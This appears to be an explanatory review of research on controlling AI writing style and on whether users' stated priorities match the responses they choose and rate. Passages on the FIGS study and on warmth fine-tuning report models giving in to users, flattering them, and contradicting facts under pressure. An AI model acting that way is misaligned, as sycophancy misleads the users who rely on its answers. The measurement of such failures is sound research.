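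| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to lower steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to lower miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to lower side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Before training, average miscalibration was close to 1, the value for leaving the text unchanged. In 13% of cases the model copied the source, which guarantees a side-effect score of zero. After training, the model stopped copying and came much closer to the goal, while the side-effect score rose slightly. In the last two rows, rewarding one kind of accuracy made the other worse, so a developer needs to reward both.

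The training did not include requests to change both attributes in opposite directions. The average side-effect score for these requests fell slightly after training, from 0.330 to 0.317, while the score for the easier requests, which change both attributes in the same direction, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The gap between the two closed almost entirely because the easier requests got worse, though Chang and colleagues interpret it as better independent control.

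### Vague words and crude formulas

"Slightly harder to read" has no fixed definition. The template used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and Chang and colleagues grouped goals and outputs into the same bands before scoring them. A model could still use different thresholds, and they acknowledge that this may cause some miscalibration.

Other evidence suggests that models interpret such words imprecisely. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of working time spent on innovation, using ten different words for the size of the increase. The model's typical choices took only five values across the ten words. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, and "drastically" led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, a smaller share than "slightly" did. When the prompt gave the current share as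 75%, all ten words led to 80%.

The model followed exact numbers perfectly in the same experiment, so the words caused the trouble. But setting a percentage is much easier than writing prose of a given formality. Tabach also had no human answers for comparison, and people might also mean less by "significantly" when there is little room left for change.

Vague wording is a weaker excuse for side effects. Whatever "slightly harder" means, it doesn't ask for more formality. The best defence of the models is that many users would expect a harder text to sound more formal, but this doesn't apply when the prompt forbids other changes or explicitly asks for less formality.

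The formulas are a more serious weakness. The formality score counts parts of speech, so nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Reading difficulty depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. When asked to make a news story much more informal, the trained model wrote that a singer was "totally getting roasted" and filled the text with "like" and "super". The filler stretched the average sentence from 23 words to 33, and the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although few readers would find the new version nearly three grades harder.

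Chang and colleagues compared the formulas with a language model's judgement of whether each rewrite had more or less of an attribute than its source. The two agreed on direction 84% of the time for length, 73% for formality and reading difficulty, and 67% for vocabulary. Guessing would give about 50%. Readers may therefore not notice some of the measured side effects on formality, and the formulas surely miss others that readers would notice. But the formulas always give the same text the same score, so inconsistent scoring can't explain a bad result.

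### Tests on newer models

The newest models in that study date from April 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test for the leading models of late 2026. Narrower tests suggest that hitting an exact level in a single attempt is still hard. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for passages at one of five reading levels. They averaged four readability formulas and defined each level as a range of that average, usually two school grades wide. Over 38 passages per model, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each landed in the requested range 32% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 21% of the time.

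In their pilot runs, passages also came out too short, and the easier the requested level, the shorter they were. At the easiest level, the researchers compensated by asking for 40% more words than they wanted.

They then had the model edit each passage in a loop. A program measures the passage's reading level, the model edits words or sentences, and the program keeps an edit only if it brings that level closer to the target and preserves enough of the names, numbers and keywords. This reached the target range in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, after about two rounds of editing on average. The program selects edits using the same measure that defines success, so the result doesn't show that readers would find the passages easier. The content check also misses facts that are altered rather than removed. A chat product could still use this method for anything a program can count, such as words or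 sentence length, instead of relying on the model's first attempt.

Smaller models still have difficulty with requests about several qualities of style. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for five levels of an attribute, then checked whether GPT-4.1 ranked the responses in the requested order. As with Kendall's tau, a score of 1 means the responses were in perfect order, however small the differences between them, and 0 means the ranking was unrelated to the requested order. These results are for stories, with and without a requested level of a second attribute.

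| Attribute controlled | Second attribute | Llama 3.2 11B, alone → with second | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Clarity | Politeness | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Formality | Assertiveness | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |

Control of formality remained good, but control of clarity often broke down. Models of similar size differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to another.

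Feedback doesn't always bring a model's output to the requested level. In *GenCtrl* (2026), small open models overshot a requested level of formality even after the prompt included both that level and the level they had produced. The match between request and result stopped improving at around 8 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

The best evidence on leading models concerns accuracy and tact. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026. Another language model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, often while sharing something painful. A judge model scored whether the tested model gave in or flattered the user, and separately whether it acknowledged the user's feelings and described them accurately. The judge's scores agreed with human scores about as closely as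 human scores agreed with each other.

A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, by 24 to 57 percentage points. It also made all eight worse at responding to feelings, and the decline was clear in five of them. A second prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Failures in responding to feelings |
|---|---|---|
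| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Current models thus respond strongly to instructions, but the side effects can be just as strong. A prompt that named both aims removed the coldness but lost some of the gain in accuracy. Two details weaken the comparison. The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, so some of the coldness was arguably requested, although a shorter accuracy prompt had the same effect on three of four models. The researchers also tuned the combined prompt by hand on the same scoring rules they later used to test it.

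### Warmth and accuracy

The opposite request, for more warmth, may reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported that models trained to be warmer made more mistakes. The final version appeared in Nature in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

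The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. All five then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

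Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates were between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the original models'. They concluded that warmth itself probably caused the warm models' higher error rates.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that models trained on warm responses should be compared with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

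| Test | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training in the original tone did about as much harm as training for warmth. This is a good reason to doubt that warmth explains all of the earlier result, but it doesn't rule that out. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which may have done damage that the smaller dataset did not. The cold responses in the earlier study may also have hidden some damage from fine-tuning, because a direct style could reduce errors by itself.

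A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports the original claim. They built a smaller dataset from tasks like those in their tests and gave every response either a warm tone or a tone suited to its subject, such as direct for mathematics and professional for medicine. Most of the general damage disappeared. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, the warm versions got worse in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50% to 27% honest responses, compared with 42% for the version with suited tones. The test has only 125 questions, but the warm version also did worse than the suited one in the other two models.

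Neither study tested a product setting like ChatGPT's warmth control, and there are reasons to expect such a setting to have a smaller effect. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the warm style and any damage apply to every answer. A setting that works through the prompt does not change them, and ChatGPT's is meant to produce only a modest change in style. OpenAI can also train its models to stay accurate under its own presets, whereas the researchers trained theirs only to imitate warm text. Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial training may be more sophisticated than theirs, and that messages combining emotion with a factual question may be rare in practice.

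When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompt instead, the losses in accuracy were generally smaller and less consistent, but accuracy still fell in some conditions, by up to 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt cut GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. It halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on medical reasoning but raised its score on mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a longer prompt led the model to write out more of its reasoning. GPT-4o mini scored best on general knowledge with a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on facts.

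All these models are at least a generation old. No one appears to have published a test comparing a current ChatGPT model's answers to the same factual questions with warmth set to More and to Less, so OpenAI's claim that presets don't change the model's abilities still has not been checked independently.

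## Whether users' stated priorities match what they reward

A control that works exactly as requested won't help a user who sets it wrongly, and people are only partly right about what drives their own judgements. Researchers test this by asking someone to judge many items that vary in several features, such as job applications with different grades and experience. They calculate how much each feature counted in the judgements and compare the results with the weights the person reports. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite evidence going back to Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971 that the two only partly agree.

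*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people instead described differences between the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with theories about what should have mattered. These explanations can be correct, but they are wrong when something less obvious determined the choice.

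Stated priorities are what users say matters to them in a survey, a setting or an instruction. Revealed weights are the priorities researchers infer from the responses users choose or rate highly. A chat user might say that accuracy matters most, because they think it should, and still give the highest ratings to long or neatly formatted answers. Custom instructions and settings menus rely on stated priorities, while reward models learn from choices and ratings.

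### The PRISM survey and ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records stated priorities and ratings from the same 1,500 people, who were born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants used sliders to show how important it was that a language model be factual, fluent, helpful, safe, creative, open to different viewpoints and in line with their own values. Each then held about six conversations, some on any topic they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject.

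At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants scored their top-rated answer on the attributes from the survey and said how much each had mattered in choosing it.

Most people in the survey rated most qualities as important. Helpfulness, factuality and fluency each averaged between 86 and 90 out of 100, and only agreement with the person's own values, at 54, was near the middle of the scale. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these ratings and the reasons people later gave for particular choices.

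### What raised the ratings

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these rated responses, from 1,396 participants and 21 models. They used simple programs to measure twelve features of each response. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey. For example, the number of cautionary phrases stood in for safety, and similarity in meaning to the prompt stood in for helpfulness. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length and formatting.

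They then compared the responses each participant received to the same prompt, adjusting for the model that wrote each response and its position on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between such responses.

| Feature | Attribute in the survey | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.7 |
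| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.9 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | +1.6 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from influencing people's preferences. The median response had 57 words, so these results compare short paragraphs with slightly longer ones and can't show whether people would also prefer two pages to one. Longer responses may also have contained more useful material that the other features didn't measure. All twelve features, together with the model and screen position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations.

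### Priorities and perceptions

If people act on their stated priorities, someone who cares more about safety should give more weight to signs of safety when rating responses. Because most participants gave high scores to most attributes, Chen and colleagues used relative priorities. They subtracted each person's average importance score and divided by that person's own standard deviation. Someone whose scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and who gives creativity 90, has a relative priority of 1 for creativity. The test then takes this form:

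weight on an attribute = average weight + γ × relative priority

If stated priorities predict ratings, γ should be positive. With the stand-ins from the text, γ averaged 0.09 across the seven attributes (standard error 0.08), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The match was clearest for helpfulness, where people who rated it as more important gave more weight to similarity with the prompt.

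The researchers also measured attributes by how participants perceived them. They used scores from half the participants to estimate how creative, factual or safe each of the 21 models seemed, then checked whether people in the other half who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that seemed strong on it. A third measure combined all twelve text features in the way that best predicted participants' perceptions.

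| How the researchers measured each attribute | Average γ, each measure alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| One matching text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features combined | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

By this last measure, stated priorities did predict what people rewarded. Models that seemed good at one thing usually seemed good at everything, so Chen and colleagues checked whether people were simply rewarding good models. When they paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, such as creativity with safety, the average fell to −0.06. People who prioritised creativity were therefore responding to something more specific than overall quality. The effect was still small, because when someone's relative priority for an attribute rises by 1, their rating of a model that seems one standard deviation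 stronger on that attribute rises by only about one point out of 100.

### Why the text measures missed it

The text measures did badly partly because they did not match what participants perceived. Numbers and capitalised words, used to estimate factual content, had almost no association with how factual participants thought their chosen response was. Cautionary phrases had no association with how safe they thought it was. Length was a better guide, because participants saw longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They also saw responses with lists and headings as more helpful.

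Someone who says facts matter most and then rewards a longer response may still be following their stated priority, because the longer response looks more informative to them. A researcher who counts numbers and capital letters to measure factual content would wrongly conclude that this person doesn't know what they want.

But the person may still misjudge the response. Extra length can add errors as well as facts, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. Setting an accuracy slider higher would express this user's priority correctly, but they might still prefer the less accurate response when shown both, because they can't always tell which is more accurate.

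Mismeasurement may not explain the whole difference between 0.08 and 0.93. Perceptions averaged over many participants contain less random error than a feature of a single response, and random error tends to hide a real match. The averages also describe models, not the responses people rated. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that the size of the gap between priorities and ratings depends on how one measures the attributes.

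Participants' reasons for particular choices fit the same pattern. When people said they had chosen a response because it was factual, they had usually also scored it as factual, but their reasons were only weakly related to any feature the programs measured. Some agreement between reasons and scores is to be expected, because people gave both in the same sitting and may have wanted to be consistent.

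### Requests for shorter and longer answers

The PRISM survey had no question about length, so the ratings can't show that people misreported how much they cared about it. The ratings do show that people's relative priorities for the seven attributes in the survey didn't predict how much length mattered to them. What people wrote in their own words was a better indication of how much it mattered.

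At the end of each conversation, participants wrote a few sentences about what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length. The search flagged 7% of participants as asking for shorter responses at least once and 24% as asking for longer ones. It missed most indirect requests, and about a quarter of its matches were false alarms.

People who had asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter responses in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight, though few people came close to that. The pattern also held when the researchers used only comments written before the ratings they were trying to explain. This is some of the best evidence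 that users' requests for brevity are sincere.

However, users' requests had no detectable link to their ratings in the same conversation. A request may reflect the responses on the screen more than the person's general taste. Someone who has just read an unusually wordy response may ask for a shorter one even if they normally like detail.

The differences between people appear to be real. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17, in units of each person's own spread of ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the same share from Arena votes, with newer models and no 50-word limit.

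Knowing that people differ is not enough to serve any one of them. With a median of six conversations per person, length weights estimated from two random halves of someone's conversations were almost unrelated. A model that ignored individual differences ranked pairs of responses correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding the written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what everyone likes, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. (PRISM-X, a later study of 530 of the same people, also found only marginal gains from individual data.)

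### Reading tastes and news topics

Fiction readers often have strong tastes and are used to describing them, so their stated priorities might match their choices more closely. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued in a text. Each person then chose between 100 pairs of passages, most of them by human authors and about 150 words long.

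A language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with about 76% accuracy. The best methods that relied on a reader's survey answers reached 61% to 63%. Chung and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap, which are that the survey questions may have been the wrong ones, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices, or that stated tastes may be unhelpful or even misleading.

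The 76% is probably too high. Training produced ten successive versions of each model, and the researchers kept the one that did best on the test choices. If they did this separately for each set of ten test choices, the best of ten independent sets of random guesses would score 74% on average. Logistic regression, a simpler method without this selection step, learned from the same 90 choices and reached only about 62%, no better than the survey answers.

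The survey answers may not have contributed much either. A language model given no information about any reader predicted the majority choice of three readers about 68% of the time. That corresponds to very roughly 60% for an individual reader, based on how often the readers agreed with one another. The study therefore shows that the survey answers were of little use, but it does not show that a reader's past choices are much more useful.

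Some survey answers did match readers' choices. In one group of nine readers who chose similarly, all nine had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices favoured suspense. A survey about genres can predict a taste for suspense more easily than it can predict which of two descriptive passages a reader will prefer.

A news study shows that people may also state the right priorities in a form that leaves out what matters. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that asks people questions and learns how much they care about each of ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles.

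The researchers also asked users to rank the ten features by importance. They used two fixed formulas to turn each ranking into weights, but neither set of weights predicted the user's choices well. The weights OPEN learned from the user's answers predicted them better. When the researchers kept the order of OPEN's weights but discarded their sizes, its predictions got worse. Some of the failure therefore comes from using a ranking instead of exact weights.

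Suppose two users both rank accuracy above brevity, and they see a full answer and a short one.

| User's weights | Full answer (accuracy 0.9, brevity 0.3) | Short answer (accuracy 0.8, brevity 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on accuracy, 0.1 on brevity | **0.84** | 0.79 |
| 0.6 on accuracy, 0.4 on brevity | 0.66 | **0.76** |

Their rankings are the same, but they want different answers. A menu that asks which attribute matters most can't tell these users apart.

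Asking for weights directly would solve this only if users could supply them. Handa and colleagues remark that people find weights much harder to give than rankings, though they did not test this. The right weight also depends on the scale of each score, which users don't see. People may also struggle to express their preferences in writing. Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of written instructions to this difficulty.

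### Whether people stand by their choices

So far, people's ratings and choices have been the standard for judging what they say about themselves. That standard is poor if people would choose differently the next day, or would accept as their own a choice they never made.

Wu tested this with a method called choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and explained why on the next page. In four of each person's comparisons, that page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. People noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

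One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In other cases, participants did not report a swap, but the reasons they gave fitted the response they had originally chosen. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point in the study.

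This is strong evidence against relying on people's explanations, but weaker evidence against relying on their choices. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Many of the pairs may have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu did not ask them to compare the same pair again, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds. When earlier researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people caught between a third and a half of the changes as they happened, perhaps because they already had firmer views.

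### Repeated ratings

Some PRISM participants entered the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 cases in which one person had rated two identical or very similar exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The 20% figure is uncertain because they also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases. Even if all the other cases fell just short of 15 points, the 136 would have to differ by more than 58 points on average for both figures to be true.

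They then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same but the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by the likely reason for the change.

| Likely reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
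| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections received 63 and 85 |

Survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no view, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People with constructed preferences do care about something relevant, but they form a judgement only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person can therefore find a neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

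The table can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because they were inconsistent. Their labels are also interpretations. PRISM participants usually rated several responses side by side, so the same greeting could have been the best on the screen one time and the worst another. A participant who used the slider to compare responses would give that greeting very different scores without being careless or lacking an opinion.

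Wording also affects judgements about caution. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This result rests on only three pairs of prompts, but it suggests that how cautious users say a model should be could depend on the example they are given.

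### Choosing again after a few days

A direct test is to show people the same pair of responses again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one response used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, they judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same response again |
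|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With ten people, these percentages are rough. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

The best large retest concerns kidney allocation rather than language models. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of these choices within and across sessions over up to two weeks, and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a similar rate of 10% to 18% for controversial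 cases.

The ten ChatGPT users were about as consistent as people deciding the hardest kidney cases. The two retests report different figures because 68% is how often two answers match, while 20% is how often one answer departs from the person's usual one. If someone picks the response they generally prefer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Even someone who knew such a user's tastes perfectly could predict only 80% of their choices, so no method of personalisation should be expected to approach 100%.

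### Error or context

The standard reply is that inconsistent choices can still carry information about a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% chance of choosing A indicates a moderate preference for A. If the remaining 20% depends on the person's mood or on which consideration came to mind, averaging over many choices still recovers the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object to applying it where someone has no preference or where the choice depends on the wording or the order of the responses.

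A change of mind can also be reasonable. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied more on the one feature they considered most important as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they believed. A system should ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they were working out their beliefs, but the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. That would help only if the reasons people give are reliable, and the choice blindness results give grounds to doubt that they are.

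Users may also seem inconsistent because different requests are treated as the same. In PRISM, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the subject was controversial. Chen and colleagues found that, for most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A user with stable tastes may want a short answer about opening hours and a long one about a contract. The user can express this with a conditional instruction but not with a single setting on a length slider.

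This argument can't explain the changes in the retests, where people judged the same responses to the same request. Those changes must come from the person, whether through mood, attention or reflection. People changed their minds most often when they had only slightly preferred one response, and in those cases they lose little by getting the other. But they also changed a quarter of their "much better" judgements three days later. A product that saves a permanent preference after one strong reaction would often save the wrong one.

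## Writing instructions, showing choices and moving sliders compared

A user who wants shorter answers can write an instruction, pick the better of two sample answers, reply to questions or move a slider. Unlike writing an instruction, picking an answer only requires users to recognise what they want, not describe it. People's statements and choices are both somewhat unreliable, so it matters which method gives a model more usable information for the same effort.

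### Written instructions and past choices

The most direct comparison used lotteries instead of text. For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang asked adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a guaranteed sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, and the agent's choices could decide their bonus. The researchers excluded people who had pasted in text or written nothing useful, which left 267 subjects.

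For each subject, one AI agent received the 13 choices and another received the written instructions. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs.

| What the agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
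| The 13 choices | 74% |

The subjects' instructions improved the model's guesses by 6 points over what it could guess about anyone, and the choices improved those guesses by 9. The three-point difference is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4.

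Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of written instructions, as long as they came from hard questions or from questions designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. A standard economic model fitted to all 13 choices was 75% accurate, so a better method of interpreting the same choices might not have helped much.

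The subjects' instructions fell short mainly because they left things out. Instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information could be put into words. The subjects wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546, slightly more than ChatGPT's free plan allows for custom instructions. But when GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and acted on them, it predicted 71%, no better than with the subjects' own instructions.

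Some people's preferences were harder to put into words. Many people prefer a guaranteed sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should not reverse. Among subjects who never showed such reversals, instructions worked almost as well as choices. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices.

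Subjects also chose which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because one lucky guess out of 13 could decide which agent came out ahead. Still, the result suggests that people can't easily tell whether their instructions are working.

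Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the choices and the instructions. When the choices and instructions favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A written preference may therefore influence one product more than another, even when both have the same record of the user's choices.

### What lotteries can show about tone and length

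The experiment shows that people can act on a preference and still leave it out of their instructions, even when they can see their own choices and money is at stake. The same could easily happen with writing style. Someone may consistently pick answers that open with the conclusion and never think to ask for that.

The size of the gap is unlikely to carry over to chat. A few numbers describe a lottery completely. The 13 new pairs were also close variants of the old ones, which favours a method based on past choices. A chat user may ask about a contract in the morning and a birthday poem in the evening, and their choice between two poems is little help in predicting which answer about a contract they would prefer. Comparing two full answers also takes longer than comparing two lotteries.

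Everyday language is better suited to describing style than risk. "No emoji" is a nearly complete instruction, but few people have a phrase for how much extra money would make up for a 10% risk of getting nothing. The subjects also wrote their instructions once, without seeing what the agent did with them, whereas a chat user can read the answer and try again. However, a user who asks for a "shorter" answer hasn't specified how much shorter, which an example can show.

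The closest comparison about writing shows a similarly small gap. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare situations in which an assistant might offer to draft a text. Predictions based on their stated priorities were right 57.7% of the time, and predictions based on patterns in their choices were right 61.3%. People ranked urgency most important, but it had no detectable effect on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the text would take to write. However, participants stated their priorities by ranking factors and did not write instructions in their own words.

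### Answering a model's questions

A model can also interview the user, so that they don't have to think of every relevant case themselves. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tested it with GPT-4. The 388 participants expressed preferences about which articles to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some of them for up to five minutes, asking them to judge examples, answer yes-or-no questions or answer open questions. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then estimated each person's answers to new cases.

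Interviews produced better estimates than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every comparison, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to confirm this for the questions about stealing bread. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

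For email addresses, GPT-4's estimates were slightly worse with the participants' written paragraphs than with no information. This may be chance, but some participants had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer that shows an example of each kind of address can catch such a mistake before it becomes a standing instruction.

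The questions did not appear to change what people wanted, since people who had been asked them responded to the new cases much like people who had written paragraphs. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Current models would presumably ask better questions, but they would also infer more from a written paragraph, so the 2023 result doesn't show how large the advantage would be today.

### Reaching a known target

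Predicting someone's choices is easier than producing what they want. When a user gives up on a response, the model may have been unable to write anything better, or the user may have failed to get it to do so. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two:

total shortfall = (best possible output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user gets)

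Each term is how much the user values that output. To measure only the part in the second pair of brackets, the researchers took an output from a model and asked people to make the same model reproduce it. This ensured that the model could produce the target and that the researchers knew exactly what each person was aiming for.

In the main experiment, 277 people tried to reproduce images with ten image generators, making five attempts at each target. Other people rated the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. A language model that rewrote a user's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images achieved 52% of the improvement that people did with the same number of attempts. Much of the apparent learning could therefore have come from trying several prompts and getting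 lucky.

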